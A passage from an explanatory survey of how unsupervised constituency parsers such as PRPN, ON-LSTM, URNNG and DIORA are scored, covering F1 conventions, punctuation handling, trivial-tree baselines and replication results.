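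*Improved Latent Tree Induction with Distant Supervision via Span Constraints* (2021) gives a reason for deleting punctuation. The treebank's guidelines largely determine where a comma or full stop attaches, and it is more important for a model to treat punctuation consistently than to follow those guidelines. This is reasonable for a model that has never seen the guidelines. But deleting punctuation only during scoring still leaves models that read commas with a clue that other models lack, because a comma often marks the edge of a phrase.

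*Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (Kim, Rush and colleagues, 2019) shows how much punctuation can affect the results. Kim and colleagues' model, URNNG, generates a sentence and its tree together and learns without reference trees. They kept punctuation in its input but ignored it in scoring. The model seemed to rely heavily on punctuation to find constituents, and when they trained it on text without any, it did no better than a right-branching tree.

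There are also two ways to average F1: sentence-level F1 is the mean of the individual sentences' scores, while corpus-level F1 pools all the spans and applies the formula once. Suppose a test set contains the cat sentence, with all four spans correct, and a 22-word sentence with 20 induced spans, 12 reference spans and 6 matches. The two sentences score 100 and 37.5, so the sentence-level F1 is about 69. Pooling gives 10 matches among 24 induced and 16 reference spans, so the corpus-level F1 is 50. Longer sentences count for more in corpus-level F1 because they have more spans.

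Longer sentences count for more in a corpus-level score and are usually harder to parse, so corpus-level scores tend to be lower than averages by sentence. On the WSJ test set, Kim, Dyer and Rush measured 47.3 by sentence and 44.5 over the corpus for PRPN, and 48.1 and 45.6 for ON-LSTM. These gaps of two to three points are larger than the gap between the two models. Among sentences of at most ten words, which all have similar numbers of spans, the two averages differed by less than one point, and the corpus-level score was higher. Averaging by sentence also requires a rule for sentences with no non-trivial spans. A two-word sentence, for example, has precision and recall of 0/0, so the scoring program has to assign it a value or skip it.

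Finally, scores depend on the length of the test sentences. In the same experiments, ON-LSTM's sentence-level F1 was 63.9 for sentences of up to 10 words, 57.5 for up to 20, 53.2 for up to 30 and 48.1 for the full test set. PRPN scored 58.4 for sentences of up to 10 words and 47.3 for the full set. ON-LSTM's lead was therefore 5.5 points when only the shortest sentences were tested, but 0.8 when all were included.

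The ranking of two models can even reverse between test sets. In their 2018 replication, Htut and colleagues trained a small version of PRPN on newspaper text and a larger version on a collection of sentence pairs from other genres. The small model had the higher average F1 on WSJ10 (62.2 against 52.4) but the lower on the WSJ test set (26.0 against 35.0). The models differed in both size and training text, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

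The name "WSJ10" can refer to two different test sets. The larger one has 7,422 sentences from the whole Wall Street Journal section, including the parts that language models train on, and its corpus-level ceiling is 88.1. In Kim, Dyer and Rush's results, "WSJ-10" means only the short sentences in the WSJ test set, and the ceiling is 83.5. The full WSJ test set has 2,416 sentences.

### Comparing scores across papers

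The table shows how four studies combined these choices. Its last row describes the setup Drozdov and colleagues used in 2019 for DIORA, a model that learns trees by compressing and reconstructing sentences.

| Study | Test sentences | Reference trees | Punctuation | Trivial spans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen, Lin and colleagues | WSJ10 | original | removed | left out | by sentence |
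| Shen, Tan and colleagues | WSJ10 and WSJ test set | original | removed | left out | by sentence |
| Kim, Rush and colleagues | WSJ test set | original | in the input, ignored in scoring | left out | over the corpus |
| Kim, Dyer and Rush | WSJ test set | original | removed | left out | by sentence |
| Drozdov and colleagues' setup | WSJ test set | binary | counted | counted | by sentence |

Williams and colleagues scored their models against binary reference trees on the entire Wall Street Journal section, not just its test set.

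Kim, Rush and colleagues looked at about twenty papers on the task and concluded that "almost no two papers were identical in their setup". Besides the choices above, the papers differed in whether they used extra training text, kept training and test sentences apart, and gave the model words or part-of-speech tags. Kim, Rush and colleagues considered it difficult to compare models meaningfully across papers, and mainly compared their own model with baselines they ran themselves.

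They also measured the effect by scoring the same models in both setups. In their own setup, URNNG had an F1 of 40.7 and PRPN 41.2. In Drozdov and colleagues' setup, URNNG scored 52.4 and PRPN 49.0. The difference between setups was larger than most of the improvements that papers in this field report, and it changed which model came first.

Under the second setup, which counts punctuation, DIORA's published score was 49.6. Attaching the final punctuation mark to the top of every tree raised this to 56.2. It made no difference to URNNG, which had already learned to put the mark there. Later in 2019, Kim, Dyer and Rush obtained the trees from the best runs of URNNG and DIORA and scored them at 45.4 and 58.9 in their own setup. URNNG therefore has three F1 scores in two papers, from 40.7 to 52.4, and DIORA also has three, from 49.6 to 58.9.

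Rescoring another group's trees is the most reliable way to compare results, but the group must have released them. The next best option is to use the same scoring program. *Improved Latent Tree Induction with Distant Supervision via Span Constraints* used the program that Shen, Lin and colleagues wrote for PRPN, in the version released with Kim, Dyer and Rush's model, but it notes that one competing paper used a slightly different evaluation and did not release its trees. *Unsupervised and Few-shot Parsing from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) reports corpus-level and sentence-level F1 in separate halves of its main results table because the earlier work it compares against used both.

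So a difference of two or three points between papers may come entirely from the scoring. Differences within one paper are safer if the same program scored all the models. Even then, the URNNG and PRPN results show that the order of two similar models may depend on the scoring conventions.

### Expert annotation and parser output

Human annotation and parser output each have their own weaknesses as a reference.

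Annotators can use a sentence's meaning and the surrounding text to decide how its words group together. But treebanks cover few subjects, and the WSJ test set contains only financial and general news from one newspaper. For a model trained on other kinds of text, this test set has unfamiliar vocabulary and longer sentences, so a low score may partly reflect the difference in subject.

Htut and colleagues used a parser in their 2019 paper on translation because their data had no treebank. They ran the Stanford Parser on the English side of the test data, computed the F1 of each induced tree against the parser's tree, and averaged the scores over sentences. They fed every model the human translations instead of letting it produce its own, so that all models were scored on the same sentences. Otherwise, two models' translations of one German sentence could differ in almost every word.

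In one of the English sentences, the Stanford Parser misparsed the phrase *a climate neutral tree* by grouping *neutral* with *tree*. The PRPN translation model correctly grouped *climate neutral*, but the scoring counted that span as an error and would have given credit to a model that copied the parser's mistake. Htut and colleagues concluded that the Stanford Parser might not be the best standard, and added a test on the expert-annotated sentences of the WSJ test set.

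Parsers make fairly few errors on newspaper text. Kim, Rush and colleagues used a parser with an F1 of 95.17 on the Penn Treebank's test set, so it disagreed with the annotators on about one span in twenty. Errors at that rate could not account for a gap of 20 points between two models, though they could easily affect a gap of one or two. Accuracy may be lower on text that is less like the parser's training data, which is also the text for which researchers most need a parser. Parsers also tend to go wrong where several groupings are possible, as in compound nouns and sentences with more than one prepositional phrase. A good score on those constructions would be the best evidence that a network had learned more than simple word order.

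Agreement with a parser also means less if the model learned from that parser. Williams and colleagues trained a network called SPINN to reproduce the Stanford Parser's trees while it learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its average F1 was 70.2 against the same parser's trees for new sentences of the kind it was trained on, but 53.4 against the treebank's trees for newspaper text. The tests differed in both the source of the trees and the type of text, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the gap. Any supervised model in the same table has the advantage of learning from the parser, but networks that induce trees don't, because they never see its output.

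Given these weaknesses, using both kinds of reference is better than using either alone. If one model beats another on parser trees for its own type of text and also on expert trees for newspaper text, neither the parser's errors nor the change of subject is likely to explain the difference. However, both tests still depend on the same conventions, because the Stanford Parser produces trees in the style of the Penn Treebank. Where the treebank's style is arbitrary, the parser's usually is too.

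### One reference tree per sentence

Both kinds of reference also provide just one tree for each sentence. *I saw the man with the telescope* has two possible trees, depending on who has the telescope. They share four of their five non-trivial spans: *the man*, *the telescope*, *with the telescope* and everything after *I*. The fifth is *the man with the telescope* in one tree and *saw the man* in the other. A network that produces a perfect tree for the reading not used in the reference therefore gets an F1 of 80.

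A related objection is that a network might have learned a consistent grammar that differs from the Penn Treebank's. Such a network would have a low F1, but so would one that had learned nothing useful. Williams and colleagues tested for this possibility in ST-Gumbel, a latent tree model trained on the same task as SPINN. Its average F1 on newspaper text was 19.0, slightly below that of random trees. They reasoned that if the model had found a better grammar than the treebank's, separately trained copies should find roughly the same one. They calculated self-F1, the average F1 between the trees of different copies. It was 49.9 for ST-Gumbel and 32.6 for random trees, so the copies' trees were more alike than random trees, but not alike enough to suggest a shared grammar.

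A high self-F1 would not have settled the matter either. Another of their models, RL-SPINN, had a self-F1 of 92.7 because nearly all of its copies produced left-branching trees. Williams and colleagues also read the trees and applied the constituent tests. ST-Gumbel had grouped words such as *discussed the* and *we briefly*, but not *the Nazi angle*, which *it* can replace. No standard theory of grammar treats *discussed the* as a phrase, so in this case the low score did not come from an unusual but defensible analysis.

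Checking trees by hand is slow, and nobody can list every acceptable tree for every English sentence, but such a list is possible for an artificial language. Kemal and Lieck used one in *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, their study of trees induced by compression. Their grammar has 19 words in six categories, including subjects, verbs and several kinds of adverb, and its sentences are two to eight words long. Some rules can apply repeatedly, so a modifier can modify another modifier, and many strings of words have several valid trees.

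A program created each sentence by applying the grammar's rules at random, and it recorded the tree it used. This tree served as the reference, as an annotator's tree does in a treebank, although any other valid trees for the same string were equally correct. Of the distinct strings, 63.1% had more than one valid tree, and the average was 4.34 valid trees per string. Strings of two or three words were never ambiguous. Among eight-word strings, 94.8% were ambiguous, and the average was 10.8 valid trees out of 429 possible binary trees.

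The model repeatedly merges neighbouring words and groups until a single list of numbers stands for the sentence, and it has to reconstruct the sentence from that list. Because individual models varied enormously, Kemal and Lieck trained 24 at a time, combined the trees of the eight that agreed most with the rest, and trained a final model on the result. They repeated the whole procedure seven times and tested each final model on strings that it had not seen, with these average results:

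| Measure | Average over seven final models |
|---|---|
| Induced tree is exactly the recorded tree | 49% |
| Induced tree is any valid tree | 93% |
| F1 against the recorded tree | 78 |
| F1 against the closest valid tree | 98 |

About half of the model's trees appear wrong when compared with the one recorded tree for each sentence, but only about one in fourteen is wrong when judged against the grammar. Most of the difference comes from sentences for which the model produced a valid tree other than the recorded one. Kemal and Lieck therefore treat F1 against a single tree as a lower bound on how well the model has learned the grammar. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because the same string could occur several times in the test set with a different recorded tree each time, and the model returns only one tree per string.

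The rise from 78 to 98 somewhat overstates the improvement, because choosing the closest of several references can only raise a score, even for a random tree. The share of valid trees is easier to interpret, because Kemal and Lieck calculated exactly how often a random binary tree would be valid, which was 15% of the time. Right-branching trees were valid 42% of the time, so a lenient test can't explain the model's 93%. Validity is still only an upper bound on correctness, since a tree in a real language can be grammatical without fitting what the speaker meant.

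It is uncertain how far this result carries over to English. The artificial language's words have no meanings, so the recorded tree is no better than the other valid ones. A newspaper sentence usually has one intended reading, which the annotators could work out from the context. Where the choice between two attachments didn't affect the meaning, they could record both. The gap between the two kinds of score is therefore probably smaller for English than the 20 points measured here, but nobody can calculate it without a list of valid trees. Kemal and Lieck make no claim about natural text and warn against comparing their F1 scores with those from real treebanks.

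The lower-bound argument is strongest for induced trees whose unmatched spans are real phrases under some reading, such as *saw the man*. It does not apply to groups such as *sat on* or *discussed the*, which would be wrong against any valid reference tree.

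## Left-branching, right-branching, balanced and random trees as baselines

A tree built without looking at the words will still contain some real phrases. Researchers therefore score several such trees against the reference trees as baselines, to see what F1 a network could reach without having learned anything. But published F1 scores for the right-branching tree on the WSJ test set range from 13.1 to 39.8, so a model with an F1 of 37 could be well above the baseline or slightly below it, depending on which published score is used.

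### How to build a trivial tree

A right-branching tree groups each word with everything after it. For the cat sentence, this gives (the (cat (sat (on (the mat))))). Its four non-trivial spans all end at the last word, and three of them (*sat on the mat*, *on the mat* and *the mat*) are in the reference tree, so F1 is 75. A left-branching tree groups each word with everything before it, which gives (((((the cat) sat) on) the) mat). Its non-trivial spans all start at the first word, and only *the cat* is in the reference tree, so F1 is 25.

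A balanced tree is as shallow as the number of words allows. In the version that Williams and colleagues used, the last two words always form a group, and the first two do so in about half of all sentences. We get this pattern by pairing the words from the right, then pairing the pairs, and so on. For the cat sentence, this gives ((the cat) ((sat on) (the mat))), which also scores 75. The previous section used this tree as an example of a network's output, so a network that produced it would do no better on this sentence than a rule that uses only the number of words.

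The two common ways to build a random tree give different results. Shen, Lin and colleagues describe a baseline that picks from all binary trees with equal probability. Williams and colleagues instead merged randomly chosen neighbours until one group was left. Four words have five possible binary trees, so the balanced one, ((a b) (c d)), has a probability of 1/5 under the first method. Its probability is 1/3 under the second, because it can be built by merging either *a b* or *c d* first. Random merging therefore favours shallow trees. For the cat sentence, the average F1 is about 29 if all 42 trees are equally likely and about 40 with random merging.

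### The effect of one full stop

Suppose we again keep the full stop as a seventh word, attached to the sentence node. The reference tree still has its four non-trivial spans, but every binary tree now has five.

| Tree | F1 without the full stop | F1 with the full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Right-branching | 75 | 0 |
| Left-branching | 25 | 22 |
| Balanced | 75 | 0 |
| Random, all trees equally likely (average) | 29 | 23 |
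| Random merging (average) | 40 | 24 |

The right-branching tree loses all its matches because each of its spans now ends with the full stop, and the only reference span that does so is the whole sentence. A right-branching tree scores 0 on a sentence of any length if the final full stop attaches to the sentence node and the reference tree keeps its original form. The left-branching tree keeps *the cat* and gains one more wrong span, so its F1 is 2/9, or about 22%. In the balanced tree, the pairs shift by one word, and *mat* plus the full stop replaces *the mat*.

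So the right-branching tree goes from joint best to joint worst, although the sentence and its phrases are the same. We can recover most of the lost score by splitting off the full stop first and then branching to the right. This gives ((the (cat (sat (on (the mat))))) .), which has three matches and an F1 of 67. The new tree still uses no information about phrases, but papers that keep punctuation seldom include it among their baselines.

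### Why the right-branching baseline is 16.5 in one paper and 39.8 in another

The same reversal appears in two much-cited tables of F1 on the WSJ test set, one in the 2018 replication of PRPN by Htut and colleagues and the other in the ON-LSTM paper by Shen, Tan and colleagues.

| Tree | Htut and colleagues | Shen, Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Right-branching | 16.5 | 39.8 |
| Left-branching | 13.1 | 9.0 |
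| Balanced | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Random | 21.3 | 18.4 |

Neither paper explains the difference, but later papers explain most of it. Drozdov, Verga and colleagues (2019) list the same 16.5 and 13.1 in *Unsupervised Latent Tree Induction with Deep Inside-Outside Recursive Autoencoders*, where they use binary reference trees and count both punctuation and the whole-sentence span. *Ordered Neurons* follows the other convention, and *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests* (2020) cites it as a precedent for deleting punctuation and ignoring trivial spans.

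Drozdov and colleagues also scored right-branching trees on test sentences of up to 40 words under similar settings, with original reference trees, no punctuation and no trivial spans, and got an F1 of 40.7. Since the low and high figures appear in the same paper, a programming error is unlikely to explain the difference.

The two traditions differ in whether they convert reference trees to binary form, count the whole-sentence span and keep punctuation, and none of these papers changes these settings one at a time. Converting a reference tree to binary form only adds spans, so a right-branching tree keeps all the matches it had. The converted tree also has as many spans as the right-branching one, so F1 can't fall below the precision measured against the original tree. *Unsupervised Grammar Induction with Depth-bounded PCFG* (2018) reports a precision of 35.4, a recall of 47.4 and an F1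 of 40.5 for sentences of up to 40 words without punctuation. Conversion alone could therefore lower the baseline from about 40 to about 35 at worst. Counting the whole-sentence span can only raise a score. We infer that most of the drop to 16.5 comes from punctuation, the only remaining setting.

It also follows that the score of 16.5 has little to do with phrases. In a sentence that ends with an ordinary full stop, a right-branching tree can match only the whole sentence and any groups the conversion program added that contain the full stop.

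Smaller discrepancies remain. In *Finding Syntactic Representations in Neural Stacks*, Merrill, Khazan and colleagues (2019) scored trivial trees against Htut and colleagues' binary reference trees and got 13.1 for right-branching and 7.3 for left-branching. They attributed the lower figures to possible differences in data processing or implementation. On WSJ10, which has no punctuation in either paper, Shen, Lin and colleagues list 61.7 for right-branching trees, while Shen, Tan and colleagues list 56.6. The 61.7 looks like a corpus-level score, because *Unsupervised Grammar Induction with Depth-bounded PCFG* reports the same number, calculated as the harmonic mean of overall precision and recall. The 56.6 is an average over sentences. The rule for scoring very short sentences with no non-trivial spans may also contribute to the difference.

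The random and balanced baselines in Htut and colleagues' table have the same scores, and the same accuracies for individual phrase types, as those that Williams and colleagues reported for the entire Wall Street Journal section. The numbers were probably carried over, in which case half of the baselines in that column come from a different set of sentences.

These details affect how we read the models' results. Htut and colleagues measured an F1 of 37.4 for PRPN, about 21 points above the right-branching tree in their table. Shen, Tan and colleagues copied the 37.4 into their own table, where it is 2.4 points below the right-branching tree. The second table can't show that PRPN failed to beat a trivial rule unless both scores come from the same settings. Mixing settings can also exaggerate a model's lead. Drozdov and colleagues had no access to ON-LSTM's trees or code, so they used its published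 score of 47.7. Their table gives the right-branching tree 16.5, which puts ON-LSTM 31 points ahead, compared with 8 in its own paper.

*Unsupervised Full Constituency Parsing with Neighboring Distribution Divergence* (2021) still listed the low left- and right-branching baselines, 13.1 and 16.5 on the WSJ test set, in the same table as its own F1 of over 60. If a table's right-branching score on the full WSJ test set is near 40, the scoring ignored punctuation. If it is below 20, the scoring almost certainly included it.

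### Scoring a trivial tree and resembling one

Tables in this field often also include the F1 between a model's trees and the left- or right-branching trees for the same sentences. This F1 measures how closely the model's trees resemble these trivial trees, and it doesn't use reference trees. A high value means that the model has largely adopted a trivial rule.

The two kinds of number are easy to confuse because F1 is symmetric. For the cat sentence, the right-branching tree scores 75 against the reference tree, so a network that induced the correct tree would also score 75 against the right-branching tree. We should expect some resemblance to right-branching trees from a good model of English, and only an extreme value is cause for concern.

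The table covers the models that Williams and colleagues trained, tested on sentences from MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from several genres. The first two columns of numbers show how closely the models' trees resemble trivial trees, and the last gives their score against parser output.

| Trees | F1 with left-branching | F1 with right-branching | F1 with Stanford Parser |
|---|---|---|---|
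| RL-SPINN | 95.0 | 13.5 | 18.8 |
| RL-SPINN, no context layer | 99.1 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| ST-Gumbel | 32.6 | 37.5 | 23.7 |
| ST-Gumbel, no context layer | 30.8 | 35.6 | 27.5 |
| SPINN, trained on parser trees | 19.3 | 36.9 | 70.2 |
| Random | 27.9 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| Balanced | 21.7 | 36.8 | 21.3 |

SPINN and ST-Gumbel resemble right-branching trees to almost the same degree (36.9 and 37.5), yet SPINN agrees with the parser three times as often, so a moderate resemblance doesn't tell us much. In the second row, trees that are 99.1% left-branching still have an F1 of 10.7 with right-branching ones, even though a left-branching tree and a right-branching tree for the same sentence have no non-trivial span in common. The whole-sentence span, which all trees for a sentence share, contributes roughly that much on these sentences, so about ten points of every score in the table don't reflect any similarity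 in structure.

### The models that learned no grammar

The models in this table learned to build trees while training on textual entailment, the task of predicting whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A model turns each sentence into a single list of numbers by combining its words and phrases in the order given by a tree, and then compares the two lists. Earlier papers had reported that models which learned their own trees did better on this task than similar models that used a parser's trees. This raised the possibility that the learned trees followed a grammar better suited to meaning than the Penn Treebank's. None of those papers had examined the trees in any depth.

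Williams and colleagues rebuilt two such models in shared code. RL-SPINN, which follows a 2017 design by Yogatama and colleagues, reads from left to right and at each step either takes in the next word or combines the two most recent items into a phrase. This choice can't be adjusted in small steps, so the model learns by reinforcement, which makes choices more probable if they led to a correct answer on the entailment task. ST-Gumbel, which follows a 2018 design by Choi and colleagues, scores every pair of neighbouring words or phrases, combines the pair with the highest score, and repeats this until the whole sentence is one item. An approximation lets ordinary training adjust the scores.

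They trained both models on nearly a million sentence pairs, five times each, with different starting weights and settings. They also trained versions with and without a context layer, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions before the model combines any vectors, so each word's vector already contains information about its neighbours.

RL-SPINN's trees were almost entirely left-branching, and the few exceptions were nearly all in sentences of fewer than seven words. On the Wall Street Journal section, its F1 was 13.2, practically the same as the score of a left-branching tree and well below the 21.3 of random trees. This design can very easily learn to build left-branching trees, because one large weight is enough to make it combine two items whenever it can, whatever the words are. The model then adds words to a running summary one at a time, much as an ordinary recurrent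 network does.

Yogatama and colleagues' own trees were less extreme, with an F1 of 41.4 against left-branching trees and 41.7 against a parser's trees. Williams and colleagues found settings that gave similar trees, but the trees were trivial when they chose settings only for accuracy on the entailment task. One of their preliminary runs produced right-branching trees instead.

Without the comparison with trivial trees, the agreement between copies of a model (self-F1) would have been misleading. RL-SPINN scored 92.7, or 98.5 without the context layer, while the version of SPINN that learned from a parser scored only 71.5. But RL-SPINN's trees resemble left-branching trees about as closely as they resemble each other across copies, so left-branching explains nearly all of their agreement.

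Self-F1 needs its own baselines for the same reason. Balanced trees have a self-F1 of 100, since the rule always gives the same tree. Random trees reach 32.6, because short sentences have few possible trees and the whole-sentence span always matches. Without the context layer, ST-Gumbel's self-F1 was 41.2, only 8.6 points above random trees. A high self-F1 is therefore useful evidence only when the trees don't resemble those produced by a trivial rule. Zhang later applied the idea of self-F1 to ON-LSTM and found its trees reasonably consistent across copies of the model.

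ST-Gumbel's trees were not trivial like RL-SPINN's, but they agreed with the reference trees about as often as random trees did. Its F1 on the Wall Street Journal section was 19.0, or 22.8 without the context layer, compared with 21.3 for random trees. Its trees were also shallow, with the average word 4.1 steps below the top, compared with 3.9 in balanced trees, 4.4 in random trees and 5.7 in the parser's trees. Williams and colleagues suggest that shallow trees may make the task easier to learn because information about each word passes through fewer combining steps.

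Random and balanced trees also helped to distinguish real patterns from chance. ST-Gumbel with the context layer grouped the first two words of a sentence 77.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for random and balanced trees and 27.7% for SPINN. This grouping is right for *the cat* but wrong for *Kings frequently*. The model also joined a negation word such as *not* to the next word in about 67% of cases, compared with 34% in random trees and 50% in balanced ones. That is sensible when *not* modifies a single word, but it splits *not at all* into *not at* and *all*. ST-Gumbel had therefore learned some regularities, but they concerned positions and particular words more than constituents.

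The most likely reason for both failures is that good trees barely improve performance on the task. Williams and colleagues tested this by training a model that can't choose its own trees and giving it balanced trees, random trees or trees from a parser. SNLI, the other collection of sentence pairs, has shorter and simpler sentences than MultiNLI. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Supplied trees | SNLI | MultiNLI | SNLI, no context layer | MultiNLI, no context layer |
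|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Parser | 81.9 | 68.2 | 81.7 | 67.6 |
| Balanced | 81.9 | 68.2 | 81.3 | 66.5 |
| Random | 81.6 | 68.0 | 80.4 | 66.2 |

With the context layer, replacing every parser tree with a random one lowered scores by 0.2 to 0.3 points, less than the difference between separately trained copies of most of the models. Without the layer, the same replacement lowered scores by 1.3 or 1.4 points, which suggests that the recurrent network had been providing much of the information that the tree was meant to provide. An LSTM with no tree scored 82.6 and 69.1, better than any row of the table. When finding constituents improves scores so little, training may well produce whatever structure is easiest to learn.

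ST-Gumbel's accuracy was higher, at 83.3 on SNLI and 69.5 on MultiNLI. A version of SPINN that combines phrases in the same way but learned its trees from a parser scored only 81.6 and 68.1. ST-Gumbel's trees do seem to have helped with the task, but they weren't syntactic, so good performance on a task is no evidence that a model's trees contain phrases.

These results concern entailment, and other training tasks may not have the same weakness. When Htut and colleagues trained PRPN as a language model on the same collections of sentences, its median F1 against the parser was between 45.7 and 48.6, and its trees did not resemble left- or right-branching trees as closely.

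### Whether a model has to beat the right-branching tree

Shen, Lin and colleagues argue that the random tree is the proper baseline for unsupervised learning, because the right-branching tree "encodes a significant fact about English structure". English puts verbs before their objects and prepositions before their nouns, so its phrases tend to branch to the right. In a language with the opposite order, such as Japanese, a left-branching tree would be the more natural guess. Somebody who knew nothing about the language would have no reason to prefer either. On the WSJ test set without punctuation, right-branching trees score 39.8 and left-branching ones 9.0, so knowing the direction adds about 31 points. A system that started with no preference and reached 39 would have learned something about English, even though it scored slightly below the right-branching baseline.

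The strength of the right-branching baseline also depends on the text. *Unsupervised Grammar Induction with Depth-bounded PCFG* notes that it is weaker on newspaper text than on speech addressed to children, because formal writing has more subjects with modifiers and more parenthetical phrases. In the same paper, the baseline's F1 without punctuation falls from 61.8 for sentences of up to 10 words to 47.4 for up to 20 and 40.5 for up to 40. A model that comfortably beats the baseline on full-length newspaper sentences can therefore have no lead on short, simple ones.

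The argument is sound if the claim is only that a system has learned something. But most papers on neural networks claim that the network has learned phrase structure, and the right-branching tree is a fair test of that claim. Greedy splitting returns a right-branching tree when all the split scores are equal, so a network that had learned nothing could get the full right-branching score. Merrill and colleagues therefore measure how much syntax a model's scores contain by how far the model outperforms the right-branching tree.

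Even if a network learned the branching direction from text, it would have learned only one fact, which applies to every sentence in the same way. A right-branching tree never contains the constituent *the cat* in our example, or any other subject of more than one word at the start of a sentence. To find those phrases, a model has to use the words. A network that has learned constituents should therefore beat every tree that ignores the words. In unpunctuated English, the strongest of these is usually the right-branching tree.

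With punctuation, the right-branching tree is no longer the strongest baseline, which affects how to read Merrill and colleagues' results. They trained small recurrent language models on Wikipedia text, gave each one a stack (a memory that adds and removes items at the top), and used the strength of the stack operations as split scores. One model reached an F1 of 31.2 and another 16.0, while the right-branching tree scored 13.1. Beating that tree doesn't by itself show that the models learned syntax, because in this setting a tree can do so merely by having some groups that end before the full stop. Merrill and colleagues included no random trees. If random trees score near the 21.3 that Htut and colleagues list, the better model's lead shrinks from 18 points to about 10, and the other model does worse than chance.

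## What language models score, and how the scores were checked

PRPN was the first latent tree learning model to achieve a strong parsing score. On WSJ10, Shen, Lin and colleagues measured an F1 of 70.0, against 61.7 for right-branching trees and 34.7 for random ones. Three older systems without neural networks had scored higher, at 71.9, 77.6 and 82.9, but they learned from part-of-speech tags, which mark each word as a noun, verb and so on, while PRPN had only the words. Right-branching trees score only about 57 when F1 is averaged by sentence, so PRPN's lead over them may have been larger than 8 points.

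### Replicating PRPN

Htut and colleagues found two reasons to distrust this result. Shen, Lin and colleagues had trained the model on the whole Wall Street Journal section, so its training data included the test sentences, though not their trees. This was normal practice in older work on grammar induction, but it doesn't measure how well a model parses new sentences. They had also used two versions of PRPN, one tuned for language modelling and the other for parsing, so the good perplexity and the good F1 came from different networks.

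In their replication, Htut and colleagues trained both versions of PRPN with the released code. The language-modelling version, PRPN-LM, has word vectors four times as large as those of the parsing version, PRPN-UP, and three times as many units per layer. The training data was either newspaper text, with the test sentences held out, or AllNLI, which combines the SNLI and MultiNLI sentence pairs and has about 280,000 different sentences.

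They also varied the rule for ending training. Researchers usually stop when a model no longer improves on a separate set of validation sentences, and here they measured improvement by either perplexity or F1 against treebank trees. The F1 rule uses labelled data, even though the network never learns from it directly. They ran each setting five times with different random starting weights. The table shows the average F1 over the runs and the median perplexity on the WSJ test set.

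| Version | Training text | Stopped on | F1, WSJ10 | F1, WSJ test set | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRPN-UP | newspaper, including test sentences | F1 | 64.7 | 26.4 | not given |
| PRPN-UP | newspaper | perplexity | 62.2 | 26.0 | 112.1 |
| PRPN-LM | newspaper | perplexity | 70.5 | 37.4 | 61.4 |
| PRPN-LM | newspaper | F1 | 66.1 | 33.4 | 81.6 |
| PRPN-UP | AllNLI | perplexity | 66.3 | 38.3 | 797.5 |
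| PRPN-UP | AllNLI | F1 | 67.5 | 36.9 | 848.9 |
| PRPN-LM | AllNLI | perplexity | 52.4 | 35.0 | not given |

The first row is a repeat of the original experiment. Its best run reached 70.9 on WSJ10, so the published 70.0 was attainable, but the average was only 64.7. Including the test sentences in the training data made almost no difference. With the same stopping rule, PRPN-UP scored 26.4 on the WSJ test set when trained with those sentences and 26.2 without them.

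More surprisingly, the version tuned for language modelling (PRPN-LM) parsed better than the version tuned for parsing (PRPN-UP). When trained on newspaper text, PRPN-LM scored 8 points higher on WSJ10 and 11 points higher on the WSJ test set, and its results varied much less between runs. A single network could therefore have produced both of the original paper's main results. On full-length sentences, PRPN-UP scored only about 5 points higher than random trees, which scored 21.3.

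Stopping on F1 didn't help PRPN-LM either, and lowered its score by about 4 points on both test sets. This is probably because training ended too early, after about 13 passes through the data instead of about 65. Tree quality may dip or stall and then improve again as the language model gets better.

In the AllNLI results, by contrast, PRPN-UP had a slightly higher average F1 on newspaper text than PRPN-LM, even though it was much worse at predicting that text. Its perplexity was 797.5, about the same as guessing among 800 equally likely words, while PRPN-LM's was 61.4. The comparison makes PRPN-UP look worse at prediction than it was, because its vocabulary had 76,000 words instead of 10,000, which makes prediction harder, and it had only 15 passes through its training text. Still, a model evidently doesn't need to predict financial news well to divide it into phrases. Words such as *the*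 and *of* may provide most of the clues, since they work in much the same way in every genre.

Htut and colleagues report a best score of 42.8 on the WSJ test set, from PRPN-LM trained on AllNLI. That was the best of five runs, which averaged 35.0 with a standard deviation of 5.4. PRPN-UP, trained on the same text, had a higher average score. Picking the best run by F1 also requires labelled trees.

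On MultiNLI, both versions scored far above the earlier latent tree models, but PRPN-LM scored lower than the other version, the reverse of their order on newspaper text. Htut and colleagues also read some of the trees and found that the larger groups were often sensible even when the smaller ones inside them looked random. For example, one tree correctly grouped *The entire Minoan civilization* but divided it into *The entire Minoan* and *civilization*.

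The replication therefore supported the main claim that PRPN learns something about phrases from text, and showed that this doesn't depend on training on the test set. But the model's score on long sentences depends heavily on the version and the training text, and the original paper reported neither scores on long sentences nor the variation between runs.

### ON-LSTM and the choice of layer

Shen, Tan and colleagues did test their model on long sentences. They took the ON-LSTM that was their best language model, trained it five times, and extracted a separate tree from each of its three layers. These are the average scores on the WSJ test set, with the standard deviation over the runs:

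| Trees | F1 |
|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 20.0 (± 2.8) |
| Layer 2 | 47.7 (± 1.5) |
| Layer 3 | 36.6 (± 3.3) |
| Right-branching | 39.8 |
| Balanced | 24.5 |
| Random | 18.4 |

Only the second layer beats the right-branching tree. The first is barely better than random trees, and the average of the three layers is 34.8. The paper's headline result therefore comes from the best of the three layers, and Shen, Tan and colleagues don't report choosing that layer in advance.

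The gap of 11 points between the second and third layers is much larger than the variation within either, so the choice of layer was not due to luck in one run. A few dozen annotated sentences would probably have been enough to find the right layer. But someone applying the method to a language without a treebank would have none, and might pick a layer whose trees are worse than those produced by a trivial rule.

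ON-LSTM's improvement over PRPN was also smaller than the paper's table suggests. Kim, Dyer and Rush scored both models by the same rules and found them less than a point apart.

Later reruns of ON-LSTM were less stable than the original. *Ensemble Distillation for Unsupervised Constituency Parsing* (Shayegh, Cao and colleagues, 2023) collected five runs of each of seven unsupervised parsers, using released models where possible and retraining the others. ON-LSTM averaged 44.3 with a standard deviation of 6.0, by far the largest of the seven. The right-branching tree scored 39.5 by the same rules, so a run one standard deviation below ON-LSTM's average would have scored below it.

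### A model with an explicit distribution over trees

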